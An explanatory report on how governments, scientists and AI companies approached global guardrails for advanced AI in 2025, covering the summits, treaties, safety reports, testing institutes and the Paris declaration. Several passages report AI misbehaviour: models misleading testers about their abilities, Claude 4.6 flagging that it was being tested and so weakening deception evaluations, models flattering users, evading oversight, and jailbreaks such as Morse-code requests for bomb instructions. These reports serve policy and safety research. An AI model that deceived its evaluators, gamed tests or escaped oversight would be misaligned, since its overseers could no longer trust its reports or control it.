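# Global guardrails for advanced AI: what governments and AI company leaders proposed in 2025

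## What are global AI guardrails, and which existed when 2025 began?

Global AI guardrails are rules, promises, tests and institutions meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence within safe limits across many countries. In 2025 governments, the United Nations and the heads of the leading AI companies argued over whether the world needs such limits, who should set them and how to enforce them. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, had already set off two years of summits, declarations and draft laws. By May 2024 the OECD (2024), an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, had counted more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives in over 70 countries and jurisdictions.

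Officials and companies both use the word "guardrail" loosely, for anything from a page of principles to a law with fines, so they can easily agree that guardrails are needed. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, started its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 "to promote guardrails for advanced AI systems at a global level", according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, says in *Our purpose* that "appropriate guardrails are required to mitigate risks".

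Most of the argument concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model more exactly, as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under that definition, a model stops counting as frontier about a year after a better one reaches the market, so a rule written only for frontier models can stop covering it even though it can still do whatever made it dangerous. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

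### Five kinds of guardrail

Guardrails differ in whom they bind and in what happens when someone breaks them. The loosest are shared principles, which describe good conduct and leave each government to act on them. The standard example is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). OECD recommendations "are not legally binding", though the organisation expects the countries that adopt them to do their best to follow them. A country that ignores the principles faces only criticism from the others.

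A voluntary commitment is more specific, because a named company or state publicly promises to do a particular thing. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they would define themselves. No court or regulator can enforce the promise, but a company that breaks it risks its reputation.

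Governments can also test models themselves through AI safety institutes, public bodies that examine advanced models and study their risks. Britain set one up in 2023, and the United States announced its own at that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Neither institute had a legal right to see a model before release, so access depended on the companies' goodwill. Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to give access, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had still not done so in late April 2024. Later that year, the two institutes did test some models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An institute that found something alarming could publish its findings or warn ministers, but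 it could not stop a launch.

The European Union's AI Act of June 2024 is binding law. It applies to companies that place AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act gives the European Commission power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The most demanding guardrail is a treaty with verification, in which states accept limits and others check that they comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works this way. Its members declare their stocks and relevant factories, an international organisation sends inspectors, and members can refer serious breaches to the UN Security Council. No such treaty existed for AI in January 2025.

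### The case for international rules, and for national ones

The governments at Bletchley gave the main reason for acting together, which is that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". A criminal in one country can use a model trained in a second to attack a hospital in a third, and the third country's regulators have no power over the developer. South Korea's minister Lee similarly said that safety work in general "cannot be achieved by the efforts of a single country or company alone", according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024).

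Advocates of international rules also argue that developers can move. If one country demands expensive tests, a company may train or launch its models somewhere more lenient. The largest developers probably can't move as easily as this argument suggests. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, observe that until the end of 2024 only a few countries and large companies had the money and data to build the most advanced models. They cite an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion in the United States, against $97 billion in China and $46 billion in France and Germany together. A company cannot easily move that capital, or the data centres and staff it pays for, to another jurisdiction. Moving also wouldn't exempt a company from the EU's rules, because they apply to products offered in the European market. A developer can still withhold a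 model from Europe, and Europeans may then face risks from a model that their regulators never examined.

The fear of falling behind matters more. Suppose two countries would both prefer that everyone proceed carefully rather than race. Each may still prefer racing to being careful alone, since the careful country would lose its lead and gain little safety. If neither can see what the other is doing, both have reason to race. An agreement helps if each side can check the other's conduct, which is why supporters of an agreement care so much about verification. Verification alone may not be enough, because a government might race to gain an advantage even if it knew its rival was being careful. Such a government would also have to expect a penalty for racing.

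The same fear makes agreement hard to reach. Kerry and colleagues describe cooperation between the United States and China on AI as "tentative and narrow", and expect the deepest cooperation among countries that are already allies. That is a problem for the case above, because the countries most worried about each other's racing are not allies.

Supporters of national rules argue that they are more accountable, because a national regulator answers to a legislature and courts, and voters can remove the people who wrote a bad rule. An international body answers to governments, some of them unelected. Needs also differ by country. A country without a frontier developer may care far more about getting access to AI for its schools and clinics than about the dangers of the next model, and tests written in English may miss failures in other languages. National rules can also change faster, since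 one parliament can amend a law within a year, while a treaty has to wait for many parliaments.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Kerry and colleagues consider such plans "premature and ill-suited" to a technology that changes so fast. They prefer countries to cooperate through a network of overlapping forums, so that the failure of one does not stop the rest. They cite the internet as an example of a system that works without a central governing body.

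The comparison holds only in part. A network operator that ignores the internet's protocols cannot exchange traffic with anyone, so those standards need little outside enforcement. A developer that skips a safety test, however, saves time and money. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that AI involves a much broader set of policy questions than moving data between networks, and that the internet's growth also magnified harmful information. Their model seems well suited to sharing research and writing technical standards, but it is less convincing for limits that somebody would profit from breaking.

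### What existed in January 2025

By the start of 2025, governments had produced six main international texts on AI. The oldest was the OECD's set of five principles, which its members adopted in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They cover inclusive growth, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, security and safety, and accountability. By May 2024, 47 adherents, including the EU, had accepted them. A revision that month added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The clearest effect of the principles has been through their wording. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty uses the OECD's definition of an "AI system", updated in November 2023, almost word for word.

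*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, set out an agenda for dealing with the risks of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries and the EU joined it. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or a failure of control, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each country would develop its own policies and could classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration doesn't limit any model or oblige any company to do anything. It is important because the United States and China both joined it and so accepted the same description of the danger.

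A few days before the Bletchley meeting, the G7 agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It offers developers "voluntary guidance" in eleven actions, including testing models before release, publishing their capabilities and limits, and protecting model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished model) from theft. It asks developers to examine risks such as models that help with biological or nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. The G7 countries put off checking whether developers follow the code, but promised to develop monitoring tools.

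At the Seoul summit of May 2024, a smaller group went into more detail. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) carries the names of ten countries and the EU. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. China joined neither text, but the Chinese developer Zhipu was among the sixteen companies that made commitments at the summit. The ministers said a model could be severely dangerous if it could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in Paris.

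The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI (2024) was the only treaty among the six. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. It adopted the text on 17 May 2024 as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no special provisions for frontier models.

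The convention places duties on the states that join it. Each must apply the convention to AI used by its public authorities and by private firms acting for them. For all other private activity, a state can either apply the same obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" and declare what they are. Norway chose the full obligations when it signed in 2024, and Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025. In either case, the state must assess and reduce risks to human rights, give people harmed by AI a way to complain, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

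The convention exempts much of what worries people about frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption would often cover a dangerous model that a company is still developing.

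Enforcement is also light. Each state that joins the Council of Europe convention sets up its own independent oversight body and reports to the other members within two years, then periodically after that. Members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention provides for no sanctions or international inspectors, and a state can leave with a little over three months' notice.

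The convention was also not yet in force. It takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists eleven signatories in January 2025: Andorra, the EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. None had ratified it. By October 2026 there were 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026, declaring that it would cover companies through the AI Act. China could not have signed, because until the convention is in force, only the Council's members, the EU and the outside states that helped to draft it may join.

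The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, adopted in September 2024, had the widest membership but covered dangerous models the least. UN member states committed to helping developing countries obtain AI skills and computing power. They also committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but left the design of both to later negotiation. They would do all this while "respecting national policies and priorities". The Compact is an annex to a General Assembly resolution and is not legally binding.

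When 2025 began, none of the six texts legally required a government or a company to restrain a frontier model. The laws that did bind companies came from individual jurisdictions. China had regulated public generative AI services since August 2023. The EU had enacted its AI Act, but the first prohibitions would apply only from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August.

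### Two events on 20 January

Donald Trump returned to the US presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI the same day. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Biden had signed it on the day the G7 announced its code, as VentureBeat noted in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*.

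The change mattered abroad because the United States had backed nearly every international text on AI. The CSIS analysis *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from a Washington research institute, lists the OECD principles in 2019, under Trump's first administration, and the Bletchley Declaration, a US-led General Assembly resolution and the Council of Europe treaty under Biden. Non-binding texts depend on governments' continued willingness to follow them, and most frontier developers were based in the United States. The United States had signed the treaty but had no duty to ratify it.

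Also on 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests, and DeepSeek let anyone download the weights. Many American officials and investors had assumed the United States had a longer lead. DeepSeek, now close to the frontier, was not among the sixteen companies that had made commitments in Seoul.

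Because R1 was free to download, it was also harder to control after release. A government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall weights from thousands of private computers, and users can strip out the safeguards. Any check has to happen before release, in the country where the developer works. Kerry and colleagues, writing three weeks later, expected that if China's success with open models shifted the centres of AI development, "the map of AI governance will also change". R1 gave the United States a reason to develop AI faster, but also a reason to want China in any agreement, because limits on American companies alone would no longer hold back the technology.

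## Did governments and scientists agree on what the dangers are?

On 29 January 2025, 96 experts published the first full international report on the risks of advanced AI. In 2023, the governments at Bletchley had agreed to support such a report. It was modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate science, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Mila, a Montreal research institute, shared the secretariat with the British government. The experts agreed on a list of dangers and largely on how much evidence there was for each, but they disagreed about how likely the worst ones were and how soon they could arrive.

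### The first International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of today's neural networks, chaired the group. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of its advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists all the members, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The writers had full control of the text and recommended no policies. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The 30 governments often said to have "backed" the report nominated advisers but did not commit to its findings.

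The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of tasks. It leaves out autonomous weapons, which other forums discuss, and does not weigh AI's benefits against its risks.

Bengio and the other writers sorted the risks into three classes. Malicious use means using AI to do harm deliberately, for instance by faking sexual images, manipulating public opinion, hacking or making biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends, including false medical advice, bias against particular groups, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI rather than from a fault in one model. For example, many people might lose their jobs, or hospitals and banks might all depend on the same few systems, so that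 one bug disrupts them together. This class also includes risks to privacy and copyright, environmental damage, and the concentration of AI research in a few countries.

Within each class, the evidence was much stronger for some dangers than for others. Scams, fake sexual images and biased outputs were already well established, although nobody had reliable figures on how often people used AI to make harmful fakes. The evidence on weapons was newer and harder to interpret. In some experiments a model wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access did, and one company raised its own rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium". But making such a weapon would still require considerable expertise and resources, and much of the relevant research is classified.

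The sharpest disagreement was over loss of control. Nearly all experts accepted that AI at the time could not cause it, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it was likely in that period, and others thought it implausible. A third group gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

Much of this disagreement stems from different expectations about how fast AI will improve. The experts expected slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress, depending on whether they thought more computing power would make AI reliable on long tasks. Someone who expects progress to stall has little reason to fear loss of control soon. After the writers stopped taking in evidence on 5 December 2024, Bengio had to add a note about o3, a new OpenAI model that had passed an abstract reasoning test he had thought was out of reach. Experts also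 disagree about whether a system able to escape control would try to, so faster progress would not settle the whole dispute.

### Later editions and the American withdrawal

The field moved too fast for a yearly report, so the group issued two updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* in late 2025. The first, published in October (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported that the best models could now complete software tasks that take a person more than two hours about half the time, compared with 18-minute tasks a year earlier. A few laboratory studies had also found that some models could detect when they were being tested and misled the testers about their abilities.

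In November, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. With ten attempts, attackers could still get past a model's defences about half the time. Both updates describe an advisory panel of 30 countries but do not name them, so they don't show whether the United States was still taking part.

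The United States did not back the second full report, published in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, which are those of the 2025 panel, including China, without the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. They may not have objected to the findings, since the administration was leaving other international bodies at the time. The administration had also shown its general attitude a year earlier, when Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025).

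The withdrawal did little damage to the science. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Harvard helped write the 2026 report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But the government with authority over most frontier developers no longer backed the shared description of the risks.

Bengio and colleagues kept the three classes but covered only "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable models. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel. Governments had never given these subjects equal weight. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety in poorer countries to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power.

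### Can rivals share safety research?

A second group of scientists considered what research the dangers called for. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 and agreed on a list of priorities, published that June as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The meeting's eight planners included Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Bengio. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI took part, along with researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They all spoke for themselves, not their employers. The listed contributors include no one from China's large AI companies or the US government's AI institute.

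The participants divided the research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** is the work of finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. One method is the "uplift study", which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Testing remains unreliable. One model gave out bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release.
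- **Development** means specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking the result. The first step is harder than it sounds, because a chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of can learn to flatter them.
- **Control** covers monitoring a system once it is in use and stepping in when it misbehaves.

Song and colleagues argued that competitors can share some of this work without losing an advantage. They pointed to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but exchange safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. The comparison makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is, because regulators can require both manufacturers to report faults, and no regulator has that power over both the United States and China. Some safety research also makes models better products. For example, developers use human ratings of a model's answers to train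 it to behave well, and the same technique makes it more useful to customers.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, including Bengio, 2025) examines whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage.

Research on how to verify the computing power used to train a model is a promising area for cooperation between countries. The developer already knows the figure, and a method for confirming it would not improve the model. Each side also has more reason to trust a method it helped to design. But an inspector could learn how a data centre is protected, and a partner could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find such flaws. The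 United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons.

The answer is different for elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best on a dangerous task. Testers need it because a model that fails a weak test may still be dangerous. But the methods that reveal a hidden ability to testers also let others use it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products. A government that shared its best methods for testing hacking ability might give its rival a better hacking tool and a way to measure further improvement. Song and colleagues accept that such methods "could be sensitive to share", but they still think a country would gain by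 warning others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse.

The argument is therefore stronger for sharing warnings than for sharing the tests behind them. But a government that receives a rival's warning without the test methods has to take it on trust, and may suspect the rival of trying to slow its AI development.

The group met again in May 2026, this time with people from 13 countries. The contributors now included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made the resilience of society a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The 2025 text had treated resilience as part of control.

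### The institutes and their new names

Governments that wanted their own evidence relied on their AI safety institutes. Ten members formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network ran three joint tests in its first nine months, beginning with a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). No single institute could easily do this work alone, because it requires people who know each language and culture well.

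The third test concerned AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the half on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records that the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. Singapore AISI, the country's safety institute, later wrote that the test had shown that agents can mishandle sensitive data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Some did not recognize that the data was private or who would see it. Human and automated graders sometimes disagreed about whether an agent had failed.

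The exercises were meant to improve methods and did not certify any model as safe or unsafe. The published participant lists for the second and third exercises do not include the United States.

China has never belonged to the network. In February 2025 it launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing Chinese research bodies. The network's members can download and test open Chinese models such as R1 after their release, but have no arrangement for seeing them earlier. For most of 2025, Chinese and American scientists could compare views on the dangers only through the international report, the Singapore meeting or private dialogues.

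Two of the founding institutes changed their names during the year. In February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias or free speech. The work on extreme risks continued. Four people who had served in the international report's secretariat under the institute's old name were still serving there in October under the new one, and the report's next edition had a full chapter on loss of control.

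The American change went further. In June the Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It still tests models for cyber and biological risks, but it also studies foreign competitors. In September it published an unfavourable evaluation of DeepSeek's models. On its page about the network, CAISI says one of its aims is to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", which would make it hard to invite China to join.

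CAISI hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025. Members there dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later, the United States was absent from the international report. It was apparently willing to work with others on how to measure AI but unwilling to endorse a shared account of its dangers.

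The new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, fits what the network now produces. Its *Best Practice* (2026), which accompanied a meeting in Seoul, is a guide to the automated testing of language models. A government that rejects all talk of catastrophe can sign such a guide, but the guide does not settle which test result should stop a release. Two years after ministers took up that question in Seoul, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still listed agreed risk thresholds as a research priority.

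### Acting before the evidence is clear

Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" in the first report. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for proof, they may be unprepared for the harm or unable to undo it. Student cheating with AI, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added that a measure adopted too early can become entrenched even if it doesn't work.

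Evidence from the year after the first report gave some support to both sides. The evidence on biological weapons grew quickly. In January 2025, one company had raised its rating of this risk to "medium", and by the autumn three leading developers could not rule out that their models would give an attacker serious help. In the October update, however, Bengio and colleagues found that headline figures for employment and wages had hardly changed, although people had adopted AI widely. In January, a parliament would have had little evidence for choosing which of these risks to regulate first.

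An early rule can also use the wrong measure for the right risk. The EU's AI Act, written when developers improved models mainly by training larger ones, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. By late 2024 developers were also getting large gains by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which the threshold does not count. The threshold isn't obsolete, since models published in 2025 accounted for the four largest training runs up to that point. The European Commission can amend it, but a treaty with the same number would be much harder to correct.

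Supporters of early action can answer that some measures are useful whichever risk turns out to be real. Companies know far more about their models than governments do, so requiring them to report incidents or admit outside testers would produce the missing evidence without governments having to guess where the danger lies. Bengio and the other writers describe two stronger measures. The first triggers specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. The second requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which puts the burden of uncertainty on the company.

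Both designs depend on tests that work, and testing has become harder. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 in 2026 and found that the model often generated statements that it was being tested. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned with its developer's intentions.

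## What did the Paris summit agree, and why did the US and the UK not sign?

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fifty-eight countries signed the closing statement, which does not mention the first International AI Safety Report, published twelve days before the summit. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, apparently for very different reasons.

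France brought more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to the Paris summit, while Britain had limited its Bletchley summit to 100 people from about 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The larger size made agreement harder but suited France, which wanted to attract investors.

### What the signatories agreed to

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), as issued by the French presidency on the last day, lists six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and better coordination of international governance.

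A few projects accompanied these aims, but none restricts what developers may build or release. Nine governments, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform to support AI in the public interest, for instance with data and computing power. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use that would work with the International Energy Agency, and proposed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on employment. Separately from the statement, 91 partners, 37 of them technology companies, formed a coalition on AI's environmental impact, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

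The summit statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments companies made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those "to information integrity", which roughly means the spread of false or misleading content.

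Many of the same governments had gone much further at Bletchley and Seoul. The Paris statement contains none of the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by then. It also doesn't mention frontier models, biological weapons, loss of control or the AI safety institutes. Its signatories did address energy, which had not come up at a summit before, and they reaffirmed their commitment to the scientific panel and global dialogue that UN members had promised in 2024.

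A footnote limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with earlier summits, so military AI is excluded. This limit doesn't explain why the statement doesn't mention weapons and hacking, because a criminal who misuses a commercial chatbot is misusing a civil product.

News reports differ on how many countries signed. The official list, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, 60 signatories in all. The French presidency's own translation, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has the same names. A lower figure of 57 comes from the English version of 11 February, which lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. That version also includes international bodies and private organisations, such as the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face,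 which the later official list omits. Computer Weekly's *UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement* gives 61 countries, which matches neither list.

China, India, Japan and all 27 EU members signed. Besides the United States and the United Kingdom, four countries that had joined the Bletchley Declaration did not sign: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. It is unclear whether these four objected to the text or never got round to signing.

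### Vance's case against regulation

JD Vance, the US vice president, used his first speech abroad to argue against heavy regulation of AI. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In this view, the main danger of early rules is that innovators will stop taking the risks needed for progress.

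Vance then argued that calls for safety rules very often came from companies that already led the market. A large company can pay lawyers and testers, and a start-up often cannot, so a safety rule may protect the large company from competition. He cited the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which he said makes small firms choose between endless compliance costs and the risk of huge fines. Some avoid the problem by blocking European users.

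He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said that America "cannot and will not accept that". His main example was the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and misinformation. He promised that American AI would remain free from ideological bias and would not become a tool for censorship. He warned other countries against buying technology from authoritarian states, saying this would mean "chaining" themselves to a master who wanted to control their information systems. CSIS reads this as a reference to China.

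Vance wanted international regulatory regimes that would encourage AI development rather than strangle it, and he invited other countries to follow the American model. Near the end of his speech, he added that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

Vance's argument about incumbents is a good reason to look closely at who drafts a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad, because much depends on the design. A testing duty that applies only to models trained with enormous computing power would cost OpenAI or Google a good deal and most start-ups nothing. It could still protect incumbents later if training became cheaper and the threshold stayed the same. Vance's two European examples concern personal data and online content. They suggest that EU law can burden small firms, but they are weak evidence of what it would cost to test a frontier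 model for dangerous abilities.

Vance's aims are also in some tension. He wanted to protect small companies from large ones, but the large ones have the most to lose from foreign rules on "US tech companies with international footprints". In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford ethics and law scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green argue that anyone who takes market fairness seriously must also ask whether a few companies should dominate AI at all. They would expect vigorous antitrust enforcement, but doubt that the Trump administration will provide it. They also argue that Vance's promise to put workers first would mean nothing without strong labour protections.

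The Paris statement includes market concentration and jobs among its priorities, so concerns about them can hardly explain why the United States refused to sign it. The government "declined to set out its reasons", according to the Law Gazette. American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS.

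Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI safety researcher who attended the summit, gives another account in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* He cites a report in The Times that the United States had made it a condition that the text not mention existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement leaves out existential risk but mentions the other two. If The Times was right, the organisers met only the condition that safety researchers minded most, and the United States still did not sign.

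### Britain's reasons

Britain's refusal surprised people more because it had started the summits. The prime minister's office said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security and the challenge AI poses to it. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) also quotes a spokesman who denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US."

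Lord Vallance, a science minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a written answer of 26 February, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces. Another minister, Twycross (2025), gave it again in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Britain therefore had no general objection to the environmental agenda that reportedly bothered the Americans. Its complaint that the text offered too little clarity on international governance was in a sense the opposite of Washington's, which was reportedly that the text contained too much of it.

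The text supports the British complaint, since it never mentions national security and, on governance, mostly endorses discussions already under way elsewhere. But it is also vague and non-binding, so Britain could easily have signed it and published its reservations. None of the three explanations includes wording that would have been acceptable. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with".

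Tasioulas and his co-authors thought the UK refused partly to stay close to the United States and partly because it already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. The trade association UKAI welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance to work with "our US partners", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought Britain was risking its reputation as a leader on safe AI. Nobody outside the government can say how much the American position influenced the decision, but the stated reasons alone seem a weak basis for breaking with the summit's hosts.

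### Why France changed the subject

France had renamed the event an "action" summit and built it around innovation, investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* said that AI systems should "serve everyone" and "preserve our sovereignty". Sovereignty was partly an industrial matter, because American and Chinese companies built most of the leading models and Europe would continue to depend on foreign technology if it only wrote rules.

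President Emmanuel Macron therefore spent much of his time promoting investment and France's electricity supply. He announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and advertised the country's nuclear power stations with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a reply to Trump's "drill, baby, drill". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". She presented a €200 billion plan, with €150 billion to come from companies and investors and €50 billion from a Commission initiative.

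Macron disagreed with Vance about regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he told the summit, reasoning that people will not adopt a technology they distrust. But CSIS observes that he described the European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, whereas the EU had until then stressed fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness.

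The wider agenda brought in more countries. Three African states had joined the Bletchley Declaration, and seven signed in Paris, along with the African Union Commission.

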